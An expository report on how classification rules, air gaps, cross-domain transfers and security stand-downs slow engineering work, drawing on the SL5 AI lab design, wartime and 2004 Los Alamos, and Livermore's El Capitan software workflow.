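# Engineering velocity inside classified, air-gapped computing facilities

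## Classified computing and how engineering speed is measured

Classified computing is the processing of secret government information on computers that outsiders cannot reach. Governments do this work in guarded rooms and buildings, on networks with no connection to the internet. People, software and hardware all need approval before they enter. Engineers at private AI labs, by contrast, download software in seconds, rent computing power from cloud companies and change their plans in the middle of the day. Could a team inside a classified facility train and improve a frontier AI model, one of the most capable of its time, as fast as a private lab?

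*Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that a June 2026 presidential memo called for deeper partnerships with AI companies and also told agencies to guard frontier models and their data centers from foreign adversaries. These goals of speed and protection may well conflict. Three months earlier, a non-profit group of security specialists had published a draft design for an air-gapped AI lab in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The design is meant to withstand state operations with budgets of up to $1 billion while preserving the speed of innovation, though the group admits that parts of it remain open questions.

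Most of the public evidence is American, because the United States publishes more about classified computing facilities than other countries do. Much of it comes from agencies and vendors with a stake in the findings.

### Levels and categories of secrecy

American officials classify most secrets under Executive Order 13526, which the Information Security Oversight Office publishes as *Classified National Security Information* (2009). They mark information Confidential if they expect its disclosure to damage national security, Secret if they expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they expect exceptionally grave damage. The order covers only information that the government owns, controls or has had produced for it, so the weights of a private lab's model (the numbers learned in training) are not classified merely because they are valuable.

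Officials may also classify a compilation of unclassified items if the combination reveals a relationship that the separate items do not. A training dataset is a very large compilation, so in principle a team could assemble a classified one entirely from unclassified items.

Nuclear weapons information has its own legal category, Restricted Data. The eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, defines this as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy. The category determines which law applies and the level indicates how much damage a leak would do, so a document can be both Secret and Restricted Data. Under the executive order, an official with significant doubt about the need to classify information must leave it unclassified. But new information that fits the nuclear definition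 counts as Restricted Data until the Energy Department's director of classification decides otherwise, so a new simulation result at a weapons laboratory may be classified as soon as it is produced.

Some intelligence, called Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI), is also restricted to formal control systems set up by the Director of National Intelligence. ODNI's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), known as ICD 705, allows people to process, store, use or discuss SCI only in an accredited Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF). The head of an intelligence agency, or an official acting for that head, must grant the accreditation. A SCIF can be an area, a room or a whole building, according to a Pentagon building standard on the document site EverySpec, and Secret or even Top Secret work does not necessarily need one. People outside government often use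 "SCIF" for any place where secret work happens, which makes the strictest construction rules seem to apply more widely than they do.

### Networks, gaps and crossings

The Pentagon sorts cloud services by Impact Level, a label for the sensitivity of the data a service may hold. The Defense Information Systems Agency's guide, *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025), covers Levels 2, 4, 5 and 6. It does not cover Level 7, which Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems.

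| Impact Level | Data | Usual connection for military users |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public and low-sensitivity unclassified data | The internet |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information | NIPRNet, the Pentagon's unclassified network |
| 5 | More sensitive unclassified data, including some national security systems | NIPRNet |
| 6 | Classified data up to Secret | SIPRNet, the Pentagon's Secret network |
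| 7 | The most highly classified data | Outside DISA's guide |

The big change in requirements comes between Levels 5 and 6. A Level 6 provider must dedicate an entire infrastructure to government customers, in buildings approved for classified processing, according to STIG Viewer's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Operating System Security Requirements Guide* (2024). DISA still expects that infrastructure to be an exact or close copy of the provider's commercial one. An engineer who knows the commercial version should therefore find the secret version familiar, but software still has to be moved into it.

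An air gap separates the two. The official glossary of the Committee on National Security Systems defines the term strictly, as a separation in which the two systems have no physical connection and data passes between them only by hand, under human control. (The committee sets security rules for national security systems. President Trump signed a policy to re-establish it in June 2026, with the director of the National Security Agency as national manager, according to Edwards (2026), in *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy*.) Engineers tend to use the term more loosely, for any system without an ordinary network connection to less secure networks. They call the less classified of two separated networks the low side and the more classified one the high side.

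Data still moves between networks of different classification through cross-domain solutions, which are approved devices or services that transfer information manually or automatically and check it against a fixed policy. NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office* page describes the office that sets the security requirements for these products and oversees their testing. A facility with a good automatic cross-domain solution is no longer air-gapped in the glossary's strict sense, and its engineers may wait far less than those who carry disks between rooms. Two facilities that both advertise an "air gap" can therefore differ greatly in engineering speed.

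A system needs an authorization to operate, which is a senior official's formal decision to let it run and to accept the remaining risk. For commercial clouds, the Pentagon splits this decision in two. DISA first grants the cloud service a provisional authorization, and then the official responsible for the military system accepts the risk of using the service for that system's data. The provisional authorization covers the service, not the company that sells it. A finished application that a vendor puts on an authorized cloud still needs its own assessment.

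Rooms and computers also need separate approvals, so a finished SCIF can't be used for classified computing until its computers are authorized. For SCI, ODNI's *ICD 703* points to ICD 705 for the physical space and ICD 503 for the information systems.

Even top-level approval does not by itself give users access to software. On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced that it had cleared AI from eight companies for Levels 6 and 7. Breaking Defense noted that some of the companies were still finalizing contract details and that the announcements gave no date for the models' availability.

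### Three degrees of isolation

Much confusion about "AI in a SCIF" comes from running together three quite different arrangements.

A commercial data center with strong security is still connected to the internet. Its owner restricts access, monitors for intruders and vets staff, but an engineer can still download a new software library within hours. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard falls into this category. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the company's description of the standard, which aims to stop most attackers who try to steal model weights, including criminal groups, corporate spies and the less targeted kinds of state-sponsored hacking. Anthropic expected to need a higher standard against state-level theft. Commercial data centers can also hold government data. Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization* allows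 some of its products to handle Level 5 data if customers turn on added controls.

A classified network has no ordinary connection to the internet, but it can join many sites. Microsoft's Secret-level cloud runs in three regions more than 500 miles apart and connects directly to SIPRNet, according to the company's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* page. People on such a network can share files and run jobs on machines in another state. The lab in the SL5 design has this kind of network, although it is described as "air-gapped." Thiergart and colleagues allow it to span several data centers and remote offices, such as San Francisco, over encrypted links.

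In a single isolated room, the computers connect only to each other. People must carry anything that enters or leaves by hand, even if it is for a colleague in the next building. The nearest equivalent in the SL5 design is the Weight Enclave, an inner zone for the systems that handle the protected weights directly. Each enclave must sit within one facility. Unlike the isolated room, it has a link to the rest of the lab's network, but the designers physically cap outbound traffic so that a thief could not extract the weights through it. Larger transfers travel on encrypted disks.

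A SCIF is a standard for the walls, doors and alarms around a workspace, not a fourth degree of isolation. The terminals inside may belong to a network that reaches across the country. For AI development, the classified network seems the right comparison in most respects, because a lab with thousands of chips and hundreds of researchers would be unlikely to put them all in one room and would lose a lot of speed if it tried.

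A lab's security level does not by itself determine how long a researcher waits for a file. The research organization RAND defines five levels for AI security, SL1 to SL5, by the strength of the attacker that a lab must withstand. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that companies may need help from intelligence agencies at the upper levels.

### One experiment, step by step

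Engineering velocity is the number of times a team changes something, tests it and learns from the result in a given period. A fast computer helps only if it shortens that cycle. Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn mathematics better if the hardest problems came late in training, and wants to test this on a small model.

An idea usually comes from outside the facility, such as from a paper, a public code repository or a conversation. High-side computers have no general web access, so researchers read on the low side and remember the idea when they return. Bringing ideas in this way is harmless, but discussing a classified result with an outside expert could reveal classified information, so some of those conversations never happen.

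*HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (Prout, Reuther and colleagues, 2024) describes how people use the supercomputers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research center that works for the US military. Nearly every user writes software there, though most have their main expertise in other fields, and their early "version 0" code is full of bugs. Prout and colleagues concluded that they could not realistically make all this code secure, so they secured the machine instead by hiding each user's files, jobs and network traffic from other users. This gives each person a sandbox for fast exploration.

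A facility can review every script before it runs or confine the script while it runs, and the choice is important for engineering velocity. Review makes the researcher wait after each edit, while confinement allows ten failed attempts in an afternoon. Thiergart and colleagues propose a network that uses both methods. In most of it, experimental code may run in confined machines before a full human review. They forbid interactive coding inside the Weight Enclaves, where all code must pass testing and receive a cryptographic signature before it runs.

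Our researcher's script also needs libraries, the ready-made packages that nearly all AI code depends on. At a private lab, one command fetches a package from the internet. On the high side, the command works only if the facility keeps a package mirror (a local copy of a public collection) that has the right version. Otherwise someone must request the package, check it and carry or send it across. One library may depend on twenty others, and the researcher may not discover that the last one is missing until the first nineteen have arrived.

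The mathematics problems are data, so an attacker can plant examples among them that corrupt a model. The SL5 design holds all external data in a physically separate staging area until automatic screening clears it. People review the flagged data, or at least a sample of it. Thiergart and colleagues concede that no current screening method is good enough against a sophisticated attacker, so the delay gives only partial protection.

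Once everything is in place, the job waits in a queue for chips, as it would at a private lab. The wait is longer at a classified facility only if the facility has fewer chips per researcher, or if the team cannot rent more from outside during a busy week.

The run itself should go at about the normal speed, since chips compute as fast in a classified facility as anywhere else. Some protections do reduce performance. Prout and colleagues cite losses of 15 to 40 percent from the software fixes for Spectre and Meltdown, two hardware flaws, but the fixes have this effect at any site that applies them. Repairs are more inconvenient, because the SL5 rules require a vendor's technician to have a continuous escort in the protected areas.

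The result is a curve of test scores. If the researcher and the team all work on the high side, they can look at it immediately and plan the next experiment. Delays arise when the curve has to leave the high side, for a colleague on the low side, a supplier trying to fix a fault, or a publication, because someone must first decide whether it is classified. In the worst case, under the executive order as published by the Information Security Oversight Office, a contractor who creates something that seems to need classification must protect it and send it to the competent agency, which has 30 days to decide. An experiment that crosses between the two sides twice can therefore be slow even if the work on each side is quick.

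### Start-up delays and recurring delays

Start-up delays come from getting clearances for people, accreditation for rooms and authorizations to operate for computer systems. They postpone the first experiment, but once they are over the team works at its normal speed. Recurring delays happen whenever the team must bring a library in or take a result out, and they lengthen the work cycle.

Suppose a project has a start-up delay of *S* days and *n* cycles, each with *c* days of work and *r* days of waiting. It then lasts *S* + *n*(*c* + *r*) days, so the start-up delay is added once and the waiting is added in every cycle. The figures below are invented and assume a team whose cycle takes four days.

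| Cycles | No delays | 100-day start-up delay | One-day wait in every cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 days | 200 days | 125 days |
| 100 | 400 days | 500 days | 500 days |
| 250 | 1,000 days | 1,100 days | 1,250 days |

On the short project, the start-up delay halves the team's average velocity, while the one-day wait in each cycle reduces it by only 20 percent. By the 250th cycle, the loss from the start-up delay has shrunk to about 9 percent, but the recurring wait still costs the team 20 percent and will continue to do so. Compared with an equally skilled rival that has no delays, a team that starts 100 days late stays 100 days behind, while a team with the recurring wait falls another day behind with every cycle.

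The same wait slows a short cycle proportionally more than a long one. A one-day wait adds about 1 percent to a ninety-day training run but turns a one-hour test into a 25-hour cycle. Isolation might therefore barely affect a frontier model's final training run while still slowing the thousands of small experiments used to decide how to set it up.

Teams reduce the effect of recurring delays in ways that the formula leaves out. They work on a second experiment while the first one waits, which helps unless the second depends on the first one's result. They also request packages in batches. A complete mirror turns many recurring delays into a single start-up delay, at least until the researchers want something newer than the copy.

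One-time delays can also recur. Each person waits for a clearance once, but a lab that hires every month faces that wait every month, and each new building needs its own accreditation. Sharing facilities and authorizations can reduce this repetition. Under ODNI's directive, other agencies may use a SCIF that met the uniform rules without a waiver. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advertises its provisional authorization as a reusable certificate that shortens each customer's own approval. This is a vendor's claim, but the two-step process exists partly to allow such reuse.

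A lab can also get through its start-up delays before it needs the facility. Thiergart and colleagues focus their first draft on construction, hardware and other items that take years to arrange, so that a lab could switch to full SL5 security within six months of deciding to. This early work takes months off the start but does much less to reduce later delays, such as a researcher's wait for yet another software library in the second year.

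## The cost of secrecy at Los Alamos in 1944 and 2004

The formula for a project's length, *S* + *n*(*c* + *r*), treats *c*, the working time in each cycle, as fixed. But secrecy can lengthen *c* if people know too little about their task to do it well. It can also halt every project in a facility at once if officials suspect that a secret has got out. Both have happened at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which designed the first atomic bombs and now runs a commercial AI model on its Venado supercomputer.

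### Computing without knowing why

Compartmentalization means giving each worker only the information that the job requires. Under this rule, about twenty people at wartime Los Alamos, most of them soldiers with technical training, ran a room of IBM punched-card machines from April 1944 without being told what the numbers meant. They were simulating implosion, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core until it can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. The operators fed a deck of cards through the machines in sequence, and each trip around the room took about a dozen machine steps and moved the simulated explosion forward by one small interval of time (Lewis, 2021, *Trinity by the Numbers*).

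The physicist Richard Feynman recalled in *Los Alamos From Below* that the group had finished only three problems in nine months when he took it over. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, got permission from the security staff for Feynman to give the operators a lecture on what they were doing. The operators began to invent better methods and work at night without supervision. They then finished nine problems in three months, which Feynman called "nearly ten times as fast." He attributed the improvement entirely to telling them the purpose of their work.

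Feynman published these recollections three decades after the war, and the first of his figures looks wrong. Lewis, who works at Los Alamos, counts eight implosion problems finished by the end of 1944, or nearly one a month. The second figure is better supported. Archer (2021), in *The Los Alamos Computing Facility During the Manhattan Project*, also written from inside the laboratory, counts 12 problems from April to July 1945, or three a month. By these counts, output rose three- to fourfold, not ninefold. Feynman's own story isn't quite consistent either, since he recalls a colleague remarking, shortly before the bomb test, that the group was finishing nearly two problems a month.

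A threefold gain is still large, but it is unclear how much of it came from the lecture. Archer says the lecture was probably in April 1945, after a March in which the group completed nothing. None of the operators had used punched-card machines before they joined, and by April they had been practicing for up to a year. Since November 1944 they had also been using new multipliers, built by IBM for Los Alamos, that needed fewer manual operations. In January 1945 Feynman replaced their supervisor, Stanley Frankel, who had set up the system. According to Feynman, Frankel had become so absorbed in making the machines do clever things that he stopped supervising anybody.

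The new multipliers and the new boss both arrived before March, when no problems were completed, so neither explains the jump in April very well. The lecture fits the timing better. But some of the problems completed in April were probably well under way in March, which would make the jump look sharper than it was.

The strongest rival explanation is a change of method. At first the operators passed a single deck of cards from machine to machine, which left most of the machines idle. Later they ran two or three problems at once, each on cards of a different color, and Archer credits this with a major part of the speedup. Lewis says the operators came up with the idea after the lecture, so the lecture may have had its effect by prompting the change. But the operators could see that machines were idle, and they might have thought of it without being told about the bomb.

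Running problems in parallel also raised the number finished per month without making any one of them faster. This became a problem when the physicist Robert Christy asked for results on the final bomb design within about a month. Feynman first said it was impossible, but the operators put everything else aside and tried. When they found a mistake in the deck of 50 cards, they recomputed about ten cards around the error instead of going back and repeating the work as they had before. The smaller deck went through the machines faster, and they merged the corrected cards into the main deck while it kept moving.

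That trick shortened the cycle itself. It worked because an error spreads only slowly to neighboring cards, which is easier to notice if one knows what the calculation represents. The trick is probably the best evidence for Feynman's view, although it comes from the same recollection. A Los Alamos National Laboratory profile credits him with cutting each calculation from three months to less than three weeks, but this seems to confuse the time each problem took with the interval between finished problems. Even the three months is uncertain, because Archer dates the end of the first calculation to May 1944, less than two months after the machines arrived.

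About 25 other people at Los Alamos did calculations on desk machines. Many were scientists' wives or members of the Women's Army Corps, and Lewis notes that nobody gave them a similar explanation of their work. In March 1944, before the IBM equipment came, Feynman and his colleagues used this group to test the new procedure. Each person did one operation and passed an index card to the next, and together they matched the speed predicted for the machines. So people can work fast without an explanation when someone else has fixed every step. The lack of one does more harm when the workers could be improving the procedure, as AI researchers spend much of their time doing.

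Feynman says that staff at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that separated uranium for the bomb, kept getting their measurements of the uranium wrong despite written instructions from Los Alamos. The Army at first refused to let the physicist Emilio Segrè visit, because its policy was to keep knowledge of the bomb in one place. When Segrè did go, he saw workers wheeling around a tank of uranium solution and learned that they meant to handle the purified material the same way. They did not know that water slows neutrons, which makes a far smaller quantity of uranium dangerous.

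The Army officers who had judged the plant safe did not know this either. Oppenheimer sent Feynman to Oak Ridge, where a colonel wanted him to give the engineers safety rules without explaining the physics. Feynman replied that people could not follow the rules unless they understood them, and the colonel agreed after thinking for five minutes. The Oak Ridge engineers then set up groups to make their own calculations and started to redesign their plants. Because of compartmentalization, they had designed a process that could easily have killed people.

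Officials still had good reasons for the policy, since each additional person who understands the whole project could leak its secrets. Feynman once borrowed a car from Klaus Fuchs, a friend in his dormitory, who was using it to carry secrets out of Los Alamos.

Some wartime secrecy caused little delay. IBM was not allowed to know where its machines were going, so it could not send an installation crew. Feynman, Frankel and their colleague Eldred Nelson assembled the machines from wiring diagrams before the Army's IBM-trained technician arrived a few days later. The first calculation began within a week of delivery.

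### The disks that never existed

In 2004 the University of California ran Los Alamos for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. On July 7 of that year, staff reported two classified computer disks missing. A week later a laser partially blinded a student who was not wearing eye protection. On July 16 the director, Peter Nanos, ordered a stand-down, a suspension of all work except that designated as critical.

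*Stand-Down of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), a report by Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, examined the effects of the 2004 stand-down. The disks reported missing had never existed. Inventory numbers for them had been entered in the records by mistake, and employees later falsified the records to hide the error. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly*, the laboratory said it might have solved the mystery quickly if not for a false inventory sheet, and it fired two people.

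Secrecy was only part of the reason for the July 2004 stand-down. When staff found in March that another classified disk had been destroyed without the right paperwork, they reported it properly, and no general stand-down followed. Managers told GAO that the July case was different because employees had ignored procedures and tried to cover up the loss. They were also worried about safety, with 98 reportable safety, security and environmental incidents in a year, up from 81 in fiscal 2002.

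Managers sorted the laboratory's work into 384 activities and restarted the least hazardous first. GAO's dates give these approximate lengths:

| Work | Activities | Length of stop |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk, such as administration and unclassified computing | 341 | Up to a month |
| Moderate risk, such as light laboratory work | 25 | Six weeks to five months |
| High risk, such as work with nuclear materials or classified disks | 18 | Mostly three to seven months |

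Some urgent work, including certain explosive tests, continued throughout under special supervision. The stand-down officially ended on May 27, 2005, more than ten months after it began.

For two months, until mid-September, Los Alamos's own scientists could not do classified computing, which is the closest match to AI development. The supercomputers never shut down, and scientists at other laboratories went on using them. The simulation program missed 3 of its 13 milestones for the fiscal year, which ended in September, and completed the last of the three in March 2005, at least five months late. An AI lab in the same position might be able to let a long training run continue, but its researchers could not start the next experiment.

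The effects reached other sites. Sandia National Laboratories, which depended on Los Alamos for a component of its neutron generators, used up a 60-day stock and then fell 300 generators short. The Pantex weapons plant in Texas finished one safety analysis about three months late and another about six months late, mainly because Los Alamos sent the necessary information on classified disks. On July 23 the Energy Department told all its other facilities to stop using their most sensitive classified disks and drives until they had counted them. Nearly all of these facilities were working normally again within six weeks, at a reported cost of $13.2 million.

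During the stop, Los Alamos destroyed about 15,000 classified disks and drives so that fewer could go missing. It moved the remaining 20,000 into 20 central libraries, where specialists counted them every day at first and later every week. Security officials expected a larger classified network to bring the total below 5,000. Besides being faster, a network that carries files between buildings leaves fewer disks and drives whose loss could close the laboratory.

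### Two estimates of the cost

Los Alamos estimated that the stand-down cost $121 million. NNSA put it at $370 million, which it called an upper bound. GAO concluded that neither figure was accurate because the laboratory had not recorded how many hours its employees spent on the stand-down.

The laboratory's and NNSA's estimates differ mainly in how they counted units that had partly reopened. GAO gives the example of a unit with labor costs of $10,000 a day that spends 40 percent of its time on low-risk work, 50 percent on moderate-risk work and 10 percent on high-risk work. Once everything but the high-risk work has resumed, the loss is $1,000 a day under the laboratory's method, but it remains $10,000 under NNSA's until the last activity restarts.

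NNSA also counted management and other support costs for the stopped work, most of which the laboratory left out. Including them would have raised the laboratory's estimate only to about $155 million, so most of the gap comes from how the two estimates treated half-open units.

Both sides had a financial interest in the answer because NNSA could refuse to reimburse costs it judged improper, and it questioned $14.3 million of them. The Los Angeles Times article *UC May Have to Chip In for Lab Closure* reported the university's objection that the government's figure included millions not directly caused by the closure. Los Alamos cost about $2 billion a year to run, so the estimates equal roughly three and ten weeks of its spending. That range is probably a better guide to the loss across the whole laboratory than the ten months between the closure's official start and end.

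### How one stop changes the average pace

If a project stops for *d* months out of *T*, its average pace falls by the fraction *d*/*T*. A team that completes ten experiments a month would complete 240 in two years. A two-month stop, like the one in classified computing, would reduce that to 220, a loss of about 8 percent, and a six-month stop would reduce it to 180, a loss of 25 percent. As with a start-up delay, the percentage is smaller on a longer project, and the same six-month stop would reduce ten years of output by 5 percent.

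The long-run loss therefore depends on how often such stops happen, and the public record gives no reliable rate. GAO lists several other stand-downs at Energy Department sites in 2003–2005, but they mostly concerned safety and involved single facilities. Security breaches were fairly common at Los Alamos. GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008) describes a contract employee's removal of classified information in 2006 as the latest in a series of high-profile incidents over almost a decade. If a laboratory lost four months in every ten years, which is a pessimistic assumption, its average pace would fall by about 3 percent. Adding a one-day wait to every four-day cycle would slow a team by 20 percent. But the four months would come all at once, and they could decide the outcome for a team in a close race.

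This arithmetic assumes that the team never catches up. At Los Alamos, almost all the programs had recovered by the end of September 2005, according to their managers, and the nuclear weapons program had changed only one major delivery date. Staff made up the time by working overtime, dropping less important tests and leaving less time to analyze results. Officials admitted that the new schedules had little room for a redesign if a test went wrong. As of GAO's report, no test had forced a redesign that the schedules could not absorb.

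## Software development for Livermore's El Capitan supercomputer

A stand-down like the one at Los Alamos is rare. In an ordinary week, programmers at a weapons laboratory lose time to smaller waits, such as for a software package to arrive or for permission to share an error log with outsiders. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) in California publishes many of its computing center's user manuals, so outsiders can tell how long some of these waits last.

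Livermore's largest machine is El Capitan, which Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) built with more than 44,000 AMD processors. NNSA uses it to assess nuclear weapons by simulation instead of test explosions. It led the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers until a Chinese machine displaced it in June 2026, according to *China's LineShine supercomputer tops global rankings* (Kovac, 2026). The programs that run on El Capitan depend heavily on public software, but the machine is on a classified network.

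### Two unclassified zones and a classified network

LLNL divides the center into an open facility and a secure one. Most of the open machines are in the Collaboration Zone, which may hold unclassified data, including some subject to export controls. A smaller Restricted Zone may also hold sensitive but unclassified nuclear information, such as details of naval reactors. The Secure Computing Facility is physically isolated from both zones and may hold Restricted Data up to the Secret level.

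LLNL's *Accessing the Collaboration and Restricted Zones* gives different access rules for the two open zones. A programmer can log in to a Collaboration Zone machine from the internet with a security token, but needs a virtual private network to reach the Restricted Zone. Restricted Zone machines may connect to Collaboration Zone machines, but not the reverse. Programmers in the Restricted Zone can put software in a directory that both zones share, while those in the Collaboration Zone can only read and run it.

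### Small copies of a machine that does not exist yet

Livermore installs small test machines on several of its networks years before a supercomputer arrives. For El Capitan, this began in 2020 (Draeger, 2025, *El Capitan Update*). The code teams had already adapted programs written for conventional processors to run on the Nvidia graphics chips in Sierra, the previous supercomputer. They now had to find out whether those programs would run well on AMD's chips, so they tested each new generation of the chips on a small system.

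RZVernal, a 40-node early machine for El Capitan in Livermore's Restricted Zone, arrived on February 22, 2022, passed its acceptance tests on April 29 and opened to its first users on May 2, according to *Level-2 Milestone 7907* (Bertsch, 2022). Livermore tested it alongside two similar machines, Tioga in the Collaboration Zone and Tenaya on the classified network, so the classified machine seems to have gone through testing at about the same time as the open ones, although Bertsch gives no date for its first users. Livermore had done the same for Sierra, with one early machine on the classified network and two on the open side, according to LLNL's *Level-2 Milestone 6007*.

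The later copies were closer still. RZAdams, which opened to users from the three weapons laboratories in early 2024, has nodes identical to El Capitan's, according to Newswise's *LLNL debuts trio of systems on new Top500 list*. Tuolumne, in the Collaboration Zone, is a tenth of El Capitan's size. Another small machine, Hetchy, is for trying out system updates before they go onto El Capitan. In Auten and Epperly's *The Road to El Capitan*, the leader of Livermore's compiler team expects any code that compiles on the early machines to compile on El Capitan too. (A compiler translates the code that people write into instructions for the processor.)

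Much of the software is unclassified, so programmers can develop it on unclassified systems and add weapon designs only after moving it to classified ones. *El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary* (LeGendre and Bertsch, 2025) lists Ares, a simulation program about 30 years old, among the unclassified codes. An AI lab may not be able to copy this arrangement in full, because its training code could be one of the things it most wants to keep secret.

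### How a Python package reaches the classified side

Ares also shows that a weapons program needs more outside software than anyone could sensibly rewrite in-house. Gamblin and Katz (2023), in *Overcoming Challenges to Continuous Integration in HPC*, counted 31 proprietary packages from inside the laboratory, 13 open-source packages that Livermore develops and 72 open-source packages from elsewhere. Draeger gives a lower figure, more than 60 libraries, probably because Gamblin and Katz also included compilers and testing tools.

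Python programmers normally install packages with a command called pip, which downloads them from PyPI, the main public collection. At Livermore they type the same command on an unclassified machine, but the request goes first to a package mirror run with a program called Nexus. Nexus returns its stored copy of the package if it has one; otherwise it fetches the package from PyPI, passes it on and keeps a copy. About every weekday morning, the system copies the entire contents of Nexus to the classified network, where programmers can install packages from that copy.

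LLNL set up this mirror to replace an older collection with a slower turnaround. The new mirror also handles JavaScript and Java packages and containers, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. All users share the mirror, so once a package has been transferred for one person, everyone on the classified side can use it. But it holds only what users have requested, not all of PyPI, so the first person to need a package has to wait for the next morning's transfer.

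The published procedure has no step for a person to review each package before it is mirrored. This makes the mirror fast, but it also means trusting a lot of public code.

### The fast way up and the slow way down

For other files, Livermore has a file interchange service, separate from the transfer services the Pentagon runs for its own networks. Its fast version uses an electronic link that carries data only from the unclassified side to the classified side. The user logs in with a one-time password and puts a file into a directory named TO. The service queues the file within five minutes, and it typically appears in a directory named FROM on the other side within 10 to 15 minutes. The user has to check for the file because no message confirms its arrival.

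Off-site computers cannot connect to the link, even through a virtual private network, so a programmer at home must first log in to a machine at the laboratory. The fast system holds a total of one terabyte. For very large one-time transfers, LLNL recommends having the operations staff write the files to tape and carry it across, which generally takes up to four hours.

Files also normally move from the classified side to the open side by tape. The user submits a file on the classified side and contacts a derivative classifier, an employee authorized to judge whether it contains classified information. If the classifier approves the file, it reaches the open side one to two hours later. The review has no published time limit, and its length presumably depends on the file and on how busy the classifier is. Users can transfer only text files this way, although a special process exists for images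 and movies.

Sending files up and sending them down also require different permissions. Anyone with accounts on both sides may send files up once a computer coordinator has signed a form, and this permission does not expire. To send files down, a user must name the kinds of files, get approval from a division leader or department head, and join a group whose files are reviewed by a particular pool of classifiers. This approval lasts one year unless the form sets another date, according to LLNL's *File Interchange Service (FIS)* (2025).

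The difference makes sense because moving an unclassified file to the classified side reveals no secrets. The file could still contain malicious code, and LLNL makes users responsible for guarding against viruses in what they send. Such code could damage files or spoil results on the classified side, but it would have trouble sending secrets out because the link only carries data in.

### Three missing libraries

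Suppose a programmer tries to build a program on the classified side on Monday morning, just after the daily transfer, and the build fails because a library is missing. On a machine with internet access, the programmer would install the library, try again, find a second and then a third missing, and have the program running within minutes.

With the daily mirror, the programmer requests the first library on the unclassified side on Monday and receives it on Tuesday. The build then stops at the second missing library, which arrives on Wednesday, and the third arrives on Thursday. The same work takes three working days, or five calendar days if the build starts on a Thursday. Pip automatically fetches a package's listed requirements, so these successive delays arise mainly with optional or unlisted dependencies, or with libraries that people compile by hand.

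Programmers can use the fast link instead of the mirror. Three transfers at 10 to 15 minutes each, with a new build attempt after every one, would take about an hour. The transfer service changes hyphens in file names to underscores, and pip relies on the hyphens to recognize a package file, so the programmer should pack the files into an archive before sending them.

Building the program first on a matching unclassified machine works better. All three failures then happen within minutes, the mirror stores the three libraries, and they are transferred together to the classified side the next weekday morning.

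| Where the programmer finds the gaps | Time until all three libraries are in place |
|---|---|
| On a machine with internet access | Minutes |
| On the classified side, using the daily mirror | Up to three working days |
| On the classified side, using the fast link | About an hour |
| On an unclassified twin, using the daily mirror | The next weekday morning |

Often even that last wait doesn't delay the work, because a team that has been developing on the low side for weeks will have sent its libraries up long before it needs them there.

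For a team with a four-day work cycle, a three-day wait in every cycle would reduce engineering velocity by 43 percent. If the wait occurred in only one cycle out of ten, the loss would be about 7 percent, and if it also lasted one night instead of three days, about 2 percent. These frequencies are invented, because Livermore publishes no count of failed builds. They suggest that preparation on the low side can make the package problem small, provided that the two sides match. A twin with a different chip or version of Python may need different files, and developers would discover the missing ones only after the move. Livermore reduces this risk by running its own operating system, TOSS, on both the test machines and El Capitan.

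The low side has delays too. On public code-hosting sites, automatic tests run on every proposed change before anyone accepts it. Gamblin and Katz explain that most supercomputing centers refuse to run such tests for outsiders, because malicious code that got past the machine's protections could read other users' files. An outside developer may therefore unknowingly accept a change that breaks a program like Ares, and Livermore's programmers then have to fix it. Livermore has worked on an isolated cluster for public tests, with no sensitive data on it. But administrators have to maintain the extra machine and keep it matched to the main ones, and supercomputer administrators are scarce. Secrecy is only part of the cause, since unclassified centers have the same problem.

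### El Capitan's year in the open

El Capitan itself spent its first year at Livermore outside the classified network.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2020 | Work starts on the first small AMD test system |
| March–May 2024 | El Capitan's computing hardware arrives |
| June 2024 | Administrators get access, and the first users follow in the Collaboration Zone |
| October 2024 | Livermore formally accepts the machine |
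| March 17, 2025 | Scheduled start of the move to the classified network |
| End of March 2025 | El Capitan is on the classified network |
| September 2025 | Planned start of regular production work |

The move happened on schedule. In December 2024, Livermore officials gave mid-March as the date, according to Salem's *Wrap up* (2024). LeGendre and Bertsch confirm that El Capitan made the transition in March 2025, and NNSA's *Quarterly Highlights* (2025) puts it at the end of the month. The project as a whole was late, since in 2022 Bertsch had expected El Capitan to be in place during 2023. Secrecy probably did not cause the delay, because the hardware did not start to arrive until the following spring.

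During the open period, teams ran unclassified problems that were too large for the test machines. Ares simulated fluid mixing with 97.5 billion cells on 2,048 of El Capitan's nodes, and ran four times as fast as it had on 4,096 nodes of Sierra. Another code, Miranda, simulated a wind tunnel on 4,096 nodes. Programmers could therefore find bugs that appear only in very large runs while they were still free to discuss them with the manufacturers.

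Four days before the move, England, Tomaschke and Futral (2025) warned users in *El Capitan Systems* that the machine's main file system would be empty afterward. Livermore then had to check with a few friendly early users that everything still worked. Some teams were still finishing entries for the Gordon Bell Prize, a supercomputing research award with an April 15 deadline. England and colleagues listed this work among the first activities after the move, so the teams presumably had to get their last results through classification review.

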